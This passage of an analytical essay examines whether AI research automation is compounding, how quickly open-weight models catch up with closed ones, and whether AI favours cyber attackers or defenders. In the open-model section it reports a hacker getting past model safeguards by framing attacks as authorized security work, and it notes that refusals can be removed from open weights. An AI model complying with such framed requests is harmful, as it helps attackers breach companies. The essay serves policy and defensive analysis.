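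Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is more optimistic about this brake, because better algorithms also mean that experiments need less compute. That helps if experiments don't have to grow as models improve. But a company can use the same algorithms to train a more capable model on the same chips. If a useful test must be a fixed fraction of the largest run, it will still take up as large a share of the chips as before.

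Ho and Whitfill suggest testing whether compute limits progress by randomly giving researchers different compute budgets and comparing what they discover. If those with ample AI help but few chips discover little, compute is the constraint. Longer waits for chips, and more ideas that work in small tests but fail at full scale, would also suggest a compute constraint. Companies have records of both. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) includes a snapshot of the company's compute allocation, and repeated snapshots would show whether experiments are taking a growing share.

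Tasks that resist automation cap the speed-up, as Amdahl's law predicts. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which rapid automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks, but they know of no data on which tasks will stay difficult. Debugging may be one, since GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. Collecting training data could be another in fields such as biology, where checking an answer may require slow real-world experiments.

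If AI's success rate stays flat on a few tasks and projects spend a growing share of their time waiting for people to do those tasks, that is a sign that the speed-up won't feed on itself. For example, OpenAI's 25% success rate at writing code to serve models would be evidence against rapid takeoff if it were still 25% a year later. AI companies have this information in their records of delegated tasks and project schedules.

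Long training runs limit how often the feedback loop can repeat. The largest take three months or more, so a company that had to train each new model from scratch could complete at most four rounds a year. In the scenario with an r above 1, the third doubling of software quality takes 2.6 months, and the ninth takes about 15 days. Progress that fast would have to come from reducing the compute needed to run models, improving an existing model repeatedly after its main training, or shortening the training runs, and nobody knows how much progress these methods can produce.

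If training time is the constraint, the interval between generations will stop shrinking even as each generation improves by more. Because companies can delay a release, the best data on that interval are the start and end dates of training runs. The companies have those dates, and their data-center operators may be able to infer them.

METR saw no obvious bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. This mildly supports forecasts of a fast takeoff, but Davidson points out that METR wasn't confident and that Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. A bottleneck that has little effect at today's pace could also limit progress at five times that pace.

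### The forecasts for 2027

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project largely accept the case for a fast takeoff. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

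Several of their methods forecast the first milestone without assuming any compounding. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its judgment about which experiments are worth running) in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates gives late 2027, and extending the uplift that staff report gives mid-2028. So even a faster but steady pace could lead to full automation soon, and the value of r would begin to matter then.

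Their full model, which does include compounding, gives a median of February 2027. They got this new date by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the speed-up they infer from METR's report, 1.7 times from AI alone. Three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance. A result that unlikely is a reason to doubt the model, but also to check METR's estimate, because if the estimate is too high, the February date is too early.

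Other reactions varied widely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

### The skeptical case

The 2026 jump may have come largely from bigger models. Todd thought so in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), which lists this and chance as the two most likely explanations for Claude Mythos Preview's high scores. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times as large. A company can bring forward several months of progress with one very large training run, but it can't keep increasing its compute that quickly.

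This reading can also explain why staff became so much more productive. A larger model writes more and better code as soon as it arrives, so measures of output jump along with test scores. But writing code faster doesn't make new data centers open any sooner. If compute mainly determines capability, the extra code might do little to bring the next model forward.

Todd also doubted that AI had helped enough to cause the jump. He cited an estimate by Greenblatt that AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Among other tests, he proposed checking whether the next one or two major models also score above the trend.

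By autumn, the evidence weighed against the simplest version of this argument, because a single large training run would not explain why Anthropic's unreleased models stayed on the steeper trend. Bigger models may still account for part of the measured rise.

A stronger objection, from Tadepalli's *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli thinks experiment compute has very likely grown faster than usual, because a company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. In a model by Greenblatt, twice the usual experiment compute would by itself raise overall progress by a factor of 1.24. In Cotra's simpler model, it would halve the uplift needed to explain a doubling of progress, from 9 to 4.5.

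In a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli estimates that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's guess of about 80%. Anthropic certainly had more chips to allocate. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. That total doesn't show how much went to experiments, or whether the share spent on them rose.

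For takeoff speed, the source of a gain matters more than whether AI gets credit for it. AI could arguably be credited with a gain from extra chips if it was the reason for buying them. But the software loop does not produce chips, and a company can move chips from other uses into experiments only until none are left to move.

Tadepalli also thinks the uplift that staff report is implausible. He calculates that a company whose AI made researchers seven times as fast should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its best models. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep current models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply an uplift of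 about 1.3 and an overall speed-up of only 1.10 to 1.12.

Asking about tradeoffs is probably better than asking people to name a multiple, because people then have to consider what they would lose. But OpenAI's question compared current models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher than 1.3. Asking Anthropic's staff what they would give up to keep using AI would be an easy way to test the twelvefold figure.

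Google's recovery is further evidence against a strong loop. Google nearly caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic in public tests during 2026, even though it reported no significant speed-up of its own. If AI's help with research now decided who led, the companies with the best internal models should have pulled away. Tadepalli concedes that Google may still be behind on unreleased models, where a widening lead would appear first.

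His remaining objection would apply even if the loop were strong. METR studied progress in automating AI research, but an AI that is superhuman at that work may still lack the data or experience to match experts in other fields. METR's report gives people who already expected progress to stall at that point no reason to change their minds. A takeoff could therefore be fast within AI research and much slower elsewhere, and a government that watched only AI companies would not notice the difference.

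Davidson separates the loop into three stages: how much research labor better AI supplies, how much that labor adds to total research effort when compute is limited, and how much better AI gets as a result. He thinks METR's findings make the first stage look much stronger than he had believed, the third a bit stronger and the second only slightly stronger. The doubling counts against the extreme view that extra labor barely helps without faster growth in compute, but it doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will cap progress at several times today's pace.

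Davidson concludes that the question "could still go either way," which seems right. Anthropic's continuing pace is good evidence against a purely one-time rise but much weaker evidence of compounding, which would require the pace to keep increasing without a matching increase in compute for training or experiments. Until companies publish their training and experiment compute alongside their pace of progress, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the speed-up is feeding on itself or being driven by added compute.

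## Measuring how quickly capabilities reach open models

When open-weight models catch up with the leading companies' closed models, anyone can use the new capabilities without those companies' permission. The diffusion lag is the time it takes them to catch up. An analyst picks a capability level, such as a benchmark score, finds the date when the first closed model reached it, and counts the days until an open-weight model did the same. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, passed several of the same score thresholds on January 20, 2025, so the lag was 130 days, or 4.3 months. The example comes from *How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis of 17 benchmarks by Håvard Tveit Ihle and his co-authors. Ihle runs one of the benchmarks.

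### When to start and stop the clock

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro plausibly lagged closed models by 52, 64 or 93 days, depending on which date the count from September 1 ends. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, where Kimi scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on September 1. Moonshot offered Kimi through its own servers 52 days later, on October 23, and promised to publish the weights by November 4 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). The public got the weights 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. On December 3, the best open-weight model was at a level that closed models had reached 93 days earlier.

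Strictly speaking, the diffusion lag is 64 days, because Moonshot could still monitor users or withdraw the model until it published the weights. EconoTimes's figure of 93 days for Kimi is the age of the best freely available capability, which grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out. It therefore overstates how long Moonshot took to catch up.

Epoch AI's two averages on the ECI differ in a similar way. Epoch AI averaged the lag over capability levels to get its October 2025 figure of about three months, and over calendar days to get its May 2026 figure of four months. The second method includes the wait between one open-weight release and the next, so the rise is poor evidence that open models are falling further behind. The 90% interval around the earlier figure, 1.1 to 5.3 months, also includes the later one.

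Analysts also have to decide what counts as a match. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 on the ECI, against 126 for GPT-4, and Epoch AI counted it as having caught up because the difference was not statistically significant. In May, Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted a match if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring the open-weight model's actual score to be higher would have raised the average lag from four months to six. Under the lenient rule, a model with fewer test results can more easily be counted as having caught up, because its margin of error is wider.

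Some lags can't be fully measured yet. If a closed model passed a threshold in June and no open-weight model has passed it by December, the lag is at least six months, but its final length is unknown. Leaving out such cases makes recent closed models look easier to match than they are, because only the quick matches have happened so far. Ihle and his co-authors avoid this bias by dating each lag to the release of the open-weight model, so their result is a backward-looking gap.

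### The readings so far

Government testers have concentrated on hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' cyber skills since 2023. It published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) in December. CAISI, the American testing body, published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers both general and cyber skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity version of the ECI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two further results, one for consumer graphics cards and one for a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

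| Date | Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Epoch AI | Models that fit on a consumer graphics card | 12 or less |
| January–September 2025 | AISI | Cyber tasks, internal tests | 6 to 10 |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, average since January 2023 | About 3 |
| Spring 2026 | Ihle and co-authors | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| Spring 2026 | Ihle and co-authors | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
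| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general skills | About 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber skills | About 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber version of the ECI | 6 to 7 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index | About 3 (2 when the weights came out) |
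| December 2026 | AISI | Three new simulated attacks | About 5 |

It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI found that the lag on cyber skills narrowed between 2025 and July 2026, and in December concluded that it had "broadly held" since July. But Ihle et al. found that the lag across all their benchmarks was shortest in January 2025, when R1 came out, and had grown since. The trend was the same on public and private benchmarks, which makes it less likely to be an accident of the choice of tests.

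Both findings could be right, since AISI measured only cyber skills. For that field, AISI's figures deserve more weight than a comparison of different organizations' results, because AISI used a fixed subset of 70 tasks to compare new models with old ones.

### Why the readings differ

A model with a short general lag can be much further behind in a particular field. By Raschka's method, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights, but it did poorly in the British and American hacking tests.

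Adding a few months to every general lag would not correct for this, because a model's lag on a particular capability can also be shorter than its general lag. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a closed model from December 2025 in general capability but one from February 2026 on cyber, so its cyber lag was two months shorter.

Open models look better on public tests than on private tests, as the four-month difference in Ihle's results illustrates. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, against 81% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, the scores were 42% and 78%. Z.ai had placed its model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

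Training to the public tests is one explanation, but there are others. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret from the developer, and a badly configured host can make an open model perform worse. Bad hosting doesn't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce some of the developer's published scores. Ihle et al. also point out that OpenAI had access to part of one of their private benchmarks, FrontierMath. That access could have raised closed models' scores and exaggerated the lag.

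Still, they suspect that the lag on real work is even longer than on private tests. Developers train models on the kinds of tasks that make good benchmarks, and large companies with closed models have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. This is speculation, as they acknowledge, but it fits CAISI's results better than the idea that open models have almost caught up.

The length of the task also matters. AISI's July study compared two open-weight models with closed ones on 70 short cyber tasks and on a simulated attack called The Last Ones. The short tasks ranged from problems a data analyst could solve to ones that need more than ten years' experience. The simulated attack has 32 steps across a company network of about 20 computers, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

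| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Match on short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Match on The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of one attack run | $46 | $1.19 |
| Cost of one run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | $85 |

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 of the attack, then stalled. Small weaknesses may have added up over the long task. Two models that complete each step 99% and 95% of the time would look similar on single steps, but if the steps are independent, the first would complete all 32 in 72% of attempts and the second in only 19%. GLM-5.2 may instead have lacked a skill needed for the next step, and AISI could not tell which explanation was right. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of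 them. The simulations also have no active defenders, so a model that does well in them might still fail against a well-guarded network.

AISI gave every model the same amount of text to work with in the simulated attack, but an attacker is more likely to have a fixed budget. The price of one Opus run would pay for about 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If each run had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of the 71 would succeed about half the time. But if the model always stalls at the same step, the extra runs would help little. At equal cost, the lag may therefore be shorter than the measured one or about the same, and measuring it would require running the cheap models many more times.

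Some models with published weights are too large to run on consumer hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up about 1,000 gigabytes, while a consumer graphics card holds a few dozen at most. Running such a model requires renting or buying a server, which a company or a criminal group can easily do, though renting leaves a trail. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer card trailed the best models by a year or less. That finding predates the large jumps in hacking ability in 2026, so the lag is worth measuring again on cyber tasks.

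The way a test handles old models can also change the measured lag. On the ECI, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model in mid-2024, while Raschka puts it 71 days behind. On an average of four benchmarks in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, it had only just caught up with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Analysts can use a measured lag to track change only if they keep the test and the matching rule the same.

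### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

Distillation probably shortens the lag, but it requires access to the stronger model, so a withheld model should take longer to match. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026, provides a rough test. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos's hacking ability by early autumn. Epoch AI's data is compatible with this. On October 23, Mantell and Stewart reported that the best open-weight model matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier, or late March to late April.

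Withholding Mythos therefore doesn't seem to have lengthened the lag much beyond its usual range. This is mild evidence that open developers can catch up with a model without copying it. But Z.ai could have learned from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June and which had a similar ECI score. A cleaner test would use a capability that no public closed model has for at least six months.

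The lag can also shrink without any new large training run. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, two months after GLM-5.2. The company attributed the entire improvement to further training of the same underlying model, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). An analyst who tracked only new data centers or large training runs would have missed this improvement.

Chip controls should lengthen the lag, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in November that about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. Yet this advantage has not produced a steadily growing lead. In *My bets on open models mid 2026*, Lambert finds this surprising, especially since the second half of 2025. Followers seem to need far less computing power than leaders, so chip controls may do more to stop open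 developers from taking the lead than to stop them from following.

Feedback from users might eventually give closed companies a more lasting advantage. In the same Interconnects post, Lambert suggests that these companies could train their models directly on it. The developer of an open-weight model can do the same with feedback from customers of its own service, but it can't see what people do with downloaded copies. If closed models begin to pull ahead mainly in fields with many paying users, training on user feedback is a likely cause.

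A developer can lengthen the lag immediately by keeping its next model closed. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 but offered Muse Spark, in April 2026, only through its own servers. Muse Spark scored 155 on the ECI, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the same month, scored 152. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the best open-weight model would have scored about three points higher.

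Alibaba also kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed. Amazon, by contrast, published the weights of Ergo on December 1. Ergo was the best American open-weight model, but Raschka puts it 177 days behind, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If no Chinese developer had published weights, the lag in early December would have been almost twice as long. A growing delay between a model's first release and the release of its weights could be an early sign that a developer is changing its policy. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the delay was only 12 days.

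Developers can also publish a model but try to remove a dangerous skill. Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training set before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). AISI still found that the model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated attacks, and it was the first open-weight model to do so. Outsiders can't tell whether removing the data made any difference without a version trained on it. In July, AISI had left open whether open models would reproduce the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in the spring. On those three tests, one did, about seven months after the jump and five months after the release of Claude Mythos 5.

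Finally, closed developers can have a capability for months before releasing it, so a lag counted from public release may be too short. Amazon's Ergo matched Claude Fable 5, and Amazon published Ergo's weights 175 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The lag was 280 days when counted from February 24, when Anthropic's staff already had the comparable Claude Mythos Preview.

The 280-day figure is the better measure of how long only a few actors have a capability. The time the public has to prepare should be measured from when the developer announces what the model can do, because keeping a model secret for six months lengthens the measured lag without giving anyone outside the company more time.

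### What the lag means for restricting access

The longer the lag, the more a government can achieve by regulating the few companies with closed models. If a dangerous capability stayed exclusive to those models for two years, a government could require the companies to screen users and use the time to prepare. With a four-month lag, the same rules would control the capability for only four months, unless the government could also stop open releases.

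The US government's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Most of the leading open-weight developers are in China, where the rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse, according to Graham Webster of Stanford, also in The Next Web.

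Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle." He wants governments to spend less effort on export bans and mandatory safeguards, and more on preparing for a world in which anyone can run a Mythos-level model on a desktop computer. He also doubts that restrictions on closed models work even while they are in place. One hacker got Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to help him attack at least 14 companies by presenting his requests as authorized security work. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten violations.

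Other evidence suggests that closed models' safeguards can offer some protection. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit SaferAI could not finish its cyber test of Claude Opus 4.7 because the model kept refusing, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused to develop an attack when the request was not framed as malicious. Users who run the weights themselves can also remove the refusals altogether. Safeguards on a closed model may not stop a patient attacker, but they make an attack take more work, and that protection disappears once an equally capable open-weight model is released.

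Restricting open models also has drawbacks. Hospitals and companies can run these models without sending private data to a developer, and researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work. A restriction that slows attackers may also keep defenders from getting the same tools. Clem Delangue, the head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders too, and his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware group can.

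Uren's argument shows that restrictions can't keep a capability away from attackers permanently, but a delay of a few months can still be useful. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers have the same capability without safeguards. Suppose those defenders need three months to find and fix the flaws in their software, and users need two more to install the fixes. Everyone is ready in time if the lag is seven months, the top of AISI's range, but if it is four months, the bottom of the range, attackers have a month to exploit flaws that some users have not yet fixed.

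The preparation time is also shorter than the lag if defenders don't get access on the first day, and it helps only those who use it. Defenders spend some of it finding out how capable the open models are. CAISI dated its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the model's release, and anyone could have been using the model during those weeks. Defenders who wait for such an assessment have already let the whole lag pass, so they have to start preparing when the closed model appears.

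Lambert doubts that withholding Mythos achieved much. In early autumn he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the model's weights had leaked in April, because there was little sign of serious harm more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. By October 30, after a surge in critical vulnerability disclosures, he still largely held this view but was nervous about it.

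By the time GLM-5.3 came out, Anthropic's partners had spent months using Mythos to find and fix flaws. Even if no harm had followed that autumn, the reason could have been either that such models are less dangerous than people feared or that the delay gave defenders enough time. Investigators could distinguish between these explanations by checking how many of the flaws that GLM-5.3 can exploit in April's versions of common software were still exploitable in September's.

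## Measuring whether AI favors cyber attackers or defenders

Once GLM-5.3's weights were public, attackers and defenders could use the same model to look for flaws in the same software. A test of the model's hacking skill can't show which side gained more, so measuring the offense–defense balance requires evidence about both sides.

### What the balance depends on

*Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton 2017) argues that "cyberspace favors attackers" is too general a claim to measure. Slayton compares the value of attacking minus its cost with the value of defending minus its cost. These quantities depend on what the attacker wants and how well each side runs its operations, so she would assess the balance between offense and defense only for a specific operation between specific opponents. She argues that attackers often succeed because their goals are simple and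 their targets are poorly managed.

Her main example is Stuxnet, the program that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. She estimates that it cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. The greatest expense was intelligence, because the details of running the centrifuges were generally not on any computer. But both sides valued the nuclear program at far more than they spent, so a high cost may not deter a determined state.

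Skilled labor made up most of the cost on both sides of the Stuxnet operation. AI makes much of that labor cheaper, but it can't look up information that nobody has written down, so it will probably lower the cost of break-ins sooner than the cost of precise physical sabotage. AI strategy depends on several balances between attackers and defenders, including how easily a rival could steal a leading model's weights or disable a data center, and a test on a web browser doesn't directly measure either of these.

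The balance can also change as both sides spend more, even if neither gets ahead. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) measures the balance as the defender's spending divided by the least an attacker must spend to reach a chosen level of success. A higher ratio means an easier attack. If a bank spends $10 million on security and a thief needs $1 million for an even chance of getting in, the ratio is 10.

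Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that growing investment tends to favor attackers at first and defenders later. Attackers initially exploit gaps in the defenses, but defenders eventually close nearly all of them. A wall along half a border protects little because an invader can go around it, so building the second half adds more protection than building the first.

A simplified software example has the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side's AI independently finds the same share p of them. The defender fixes a share f of the flaws it finds. The attacker can use any flaw that it has found and the defender has not fixed:

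usable flaws = 100 × p × (1 − f × p)

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If a program has 100 flaws and better AI raises the share that each side independently finds from 50% to 99%, the attacker finds almost twice as many. But if the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the number the attacker can use falls from 25 to about one. If the defender fixes only half or less of what it finds, better AI keeps helping the attacker. A rise in attack capability alone therefore doesn't show that the balance has shifted toward attackers.

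Theory can't settle which case applies. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine published arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's. It is more useful to measure the two sides in pairs:

| Attack side | Defense side | Sign of a shift toward attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | Flaws fixed | The backlog of serious, unfixed flaws grows |
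| Time from a published fix to a working attack | Time until users have the fix | Attacks are ready before users update |
| Cost of an attack | Cost of protection | Defenders must spend more to offset each dollar of attack |
| Success in an undefended test network | Success against active defenders | Attackers win more often even when defenders have equally good AI |
| Attempted attacks | Actual break-ins and losses | A larger share of attempts succeed, or losses rise |

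### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which often depends on volunteers. The security firm VulnCheck compared two of the ledger's updates in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Between September 8 and November 2, 2026, the number of findings rose from 26,153 to 37,966, while the number marked as fixed rose only from 202 to 217. By the later date, 0.6% of the findings were marked as fixed.

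The true backlog is probably much smaller, because the ledger's total appears to include suspected flaws that nobody has checked. The ledger opened in May with 23,019 findings, the same number that Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives as the model's own estimate before human review. The ledger's count of fixes is also probably too low. Anthropic notes that maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it, and VulnCheck itself traced 442 entries in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

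A fairer ratio counts only serious flaws that someone has reported to the software's maintainers. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 and maintainers had patched 75, or 14%. Many of the reports were only weeks old, so the figure is a poor guide to how many flaws would remain unfixed. A better indicator would be the share of serious flaws that maintainers fix within 30, 60 and 90 days of a report. Tracking it each quarter would show whether maintainers are falling behind or just have a larger number of recent reports.

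Defenders vary greatly in how quickly they can fix flaws, as Slayton's argument would predict. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from about 21 a month in 2025, according to HEAL Security's *Mozilla Patches 423 Firefox 0-Day Vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos*. Anthropic reports that companies used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely in their own code. But some volunteer maintainers asked Anthropic to send bug reports more slowly.

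Even a rich company can fall behind on fixing the bugs that AI finds. *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) describes a Microsoft meeting in May where a manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up. In April alone, Claude Mythos Preview had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software.

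Raw counts of findings also give trivial bugs as much weight as dangerous ones. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's automated scanner and confirmed six as low-severity flaws. The other nine await assessment. Reviewers confirmed a larger share of the 1,752 flaws that Anthropic's Mythos had rated as serious, finding that 91% were real and 62% were serious.

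Measuring how often different people or models find the same flaw would also help to show whether defenders are close to having found nearly all the flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that this is happening more often. A high rate makes each fix more valuable, because the fix probably removes a flaw that attackers would have found, but it also makes each unfixed flaw more dangerous.

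The other measure is how many serious flaws each new model finds in software that earlier models have already searched. Mythos found 271 in Firefox in the spring. In November, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found another 81, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The lower number could mean that Firefox is running out of flaws that AI can find, but the two companies may have searched different parts of the browser or put in different amounts of effort. A fair comparison would use the same code and computing budget for both models.

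### The patching window

Epoch AI's Firefox test measured the window between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' computers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, at about $1,000 per attack. The model had only the information available when each version came out. The researchers allowed 48 hours per attack, and the fastest took 12.

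Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a fix becomes public just after one update and goes out in the next, users wait seven days for it. If attackers need 12 hours to build an attack, users would be exposed for the remaining six and a half days, even if they install the update immediately. Daily updates would cut the longest exposure to 12 hours.

People who delay installing an update stay exposed for longer, so the 12 hours should be compared with the share of users who have the fix after a day, a week and a month. Browser makers can estimate that share from requests to their update servers, and publishing it would show whether faster releases protect people.

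Ament and colleagues' study is good evidence that attackers can beat Firefox's release schedule, but it doesn't measure how many users those attackers would harm. The researchers make no claim about how open models affect the overall balance between attackers and defenders. Similar attempts on Chrome failed, though the researchers warn that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Mozilla has also fixed another flaw that they reported, which should make future attacks of this kind harder.

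Closed models may be faster. iMasters' *Anthropic prova que IA pode transformar um patch em exploit* (2026) reports that Mythos took one hour in an Anthropic test on real flaws. Attackers can sometimes begin before a fix exists. Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use, leaked in October. Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit them 12 hours before the fix came out, according to Ezra and Zhang's *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (2026), in the newsletter of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

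Attackers can start work even before a fix is published. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw after he gave them only a rough idea of what it involved. Measurements that start with the published fix may therefore understate how much time attackers have. It would be better to start measuring at the first public hint of the flaw.

Anthropic has shortened its disclosure deadline because flaws are being discovered faster. From January 2027, it will normally give software makers 30 days, instead of 90, to deal with a serious flaw before it makes the flaw public. It no longer assumes that a flaw will stay private for months. This change is useful evidence because Anthropic can see how often other people find the same flaws it does. But a shorter deadline doesn't give volunteers more time to write fixes, and Anthropic will still negotiate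 longer timelines for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

### The cost of attack and protection

The $1,000 price of a Firefox attack excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on its Firefox research, or at least $17,000 per successful attack. A criminal group would also have to pay for some preparation, but could spread that cost over many attacks. The $1,000 figure is the better guide to the cost of repeating the attack, and the $17,000 figure is the better guide to the cost of starting from nothing.

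Epoch AI also spent about $100,000 on Chrome but did not produce a working attack. With the same model and similar spending, the outcome depended on the target. This supports Slayton's view that the balance depends on the particular defender, though a single comparison isn't enough to tell whether Google's engineering or Epoch AI's choice of approach made the difference.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's ratio also requires the defender's costs. For Firefox, these include finding and fixing flaws, testing the fixes and releasing updates more often. Suppose, for illustration, that spending an extra $1 million a year on defense raised the cost of an attack from $1,000 to $100,000. Spread over Firefox's roughly 200 million users, the extra spending would be half a cent per user each year. A school that runs its own server has to pay someone to install the update and can't spread that cost over millions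 of users.

A fall in the cost of attacks also changes who is at risk. If the cost of an attack falls from $100,000 to $1,000, targets worth between $1,000 and $100,000 to an attacker become worth attacking. An early sign of a shift toward attackers might therefore be a rise in sophisticated attacks on schools, clinics and small firms, rather than on banks.

### Simulated networks and real attacks

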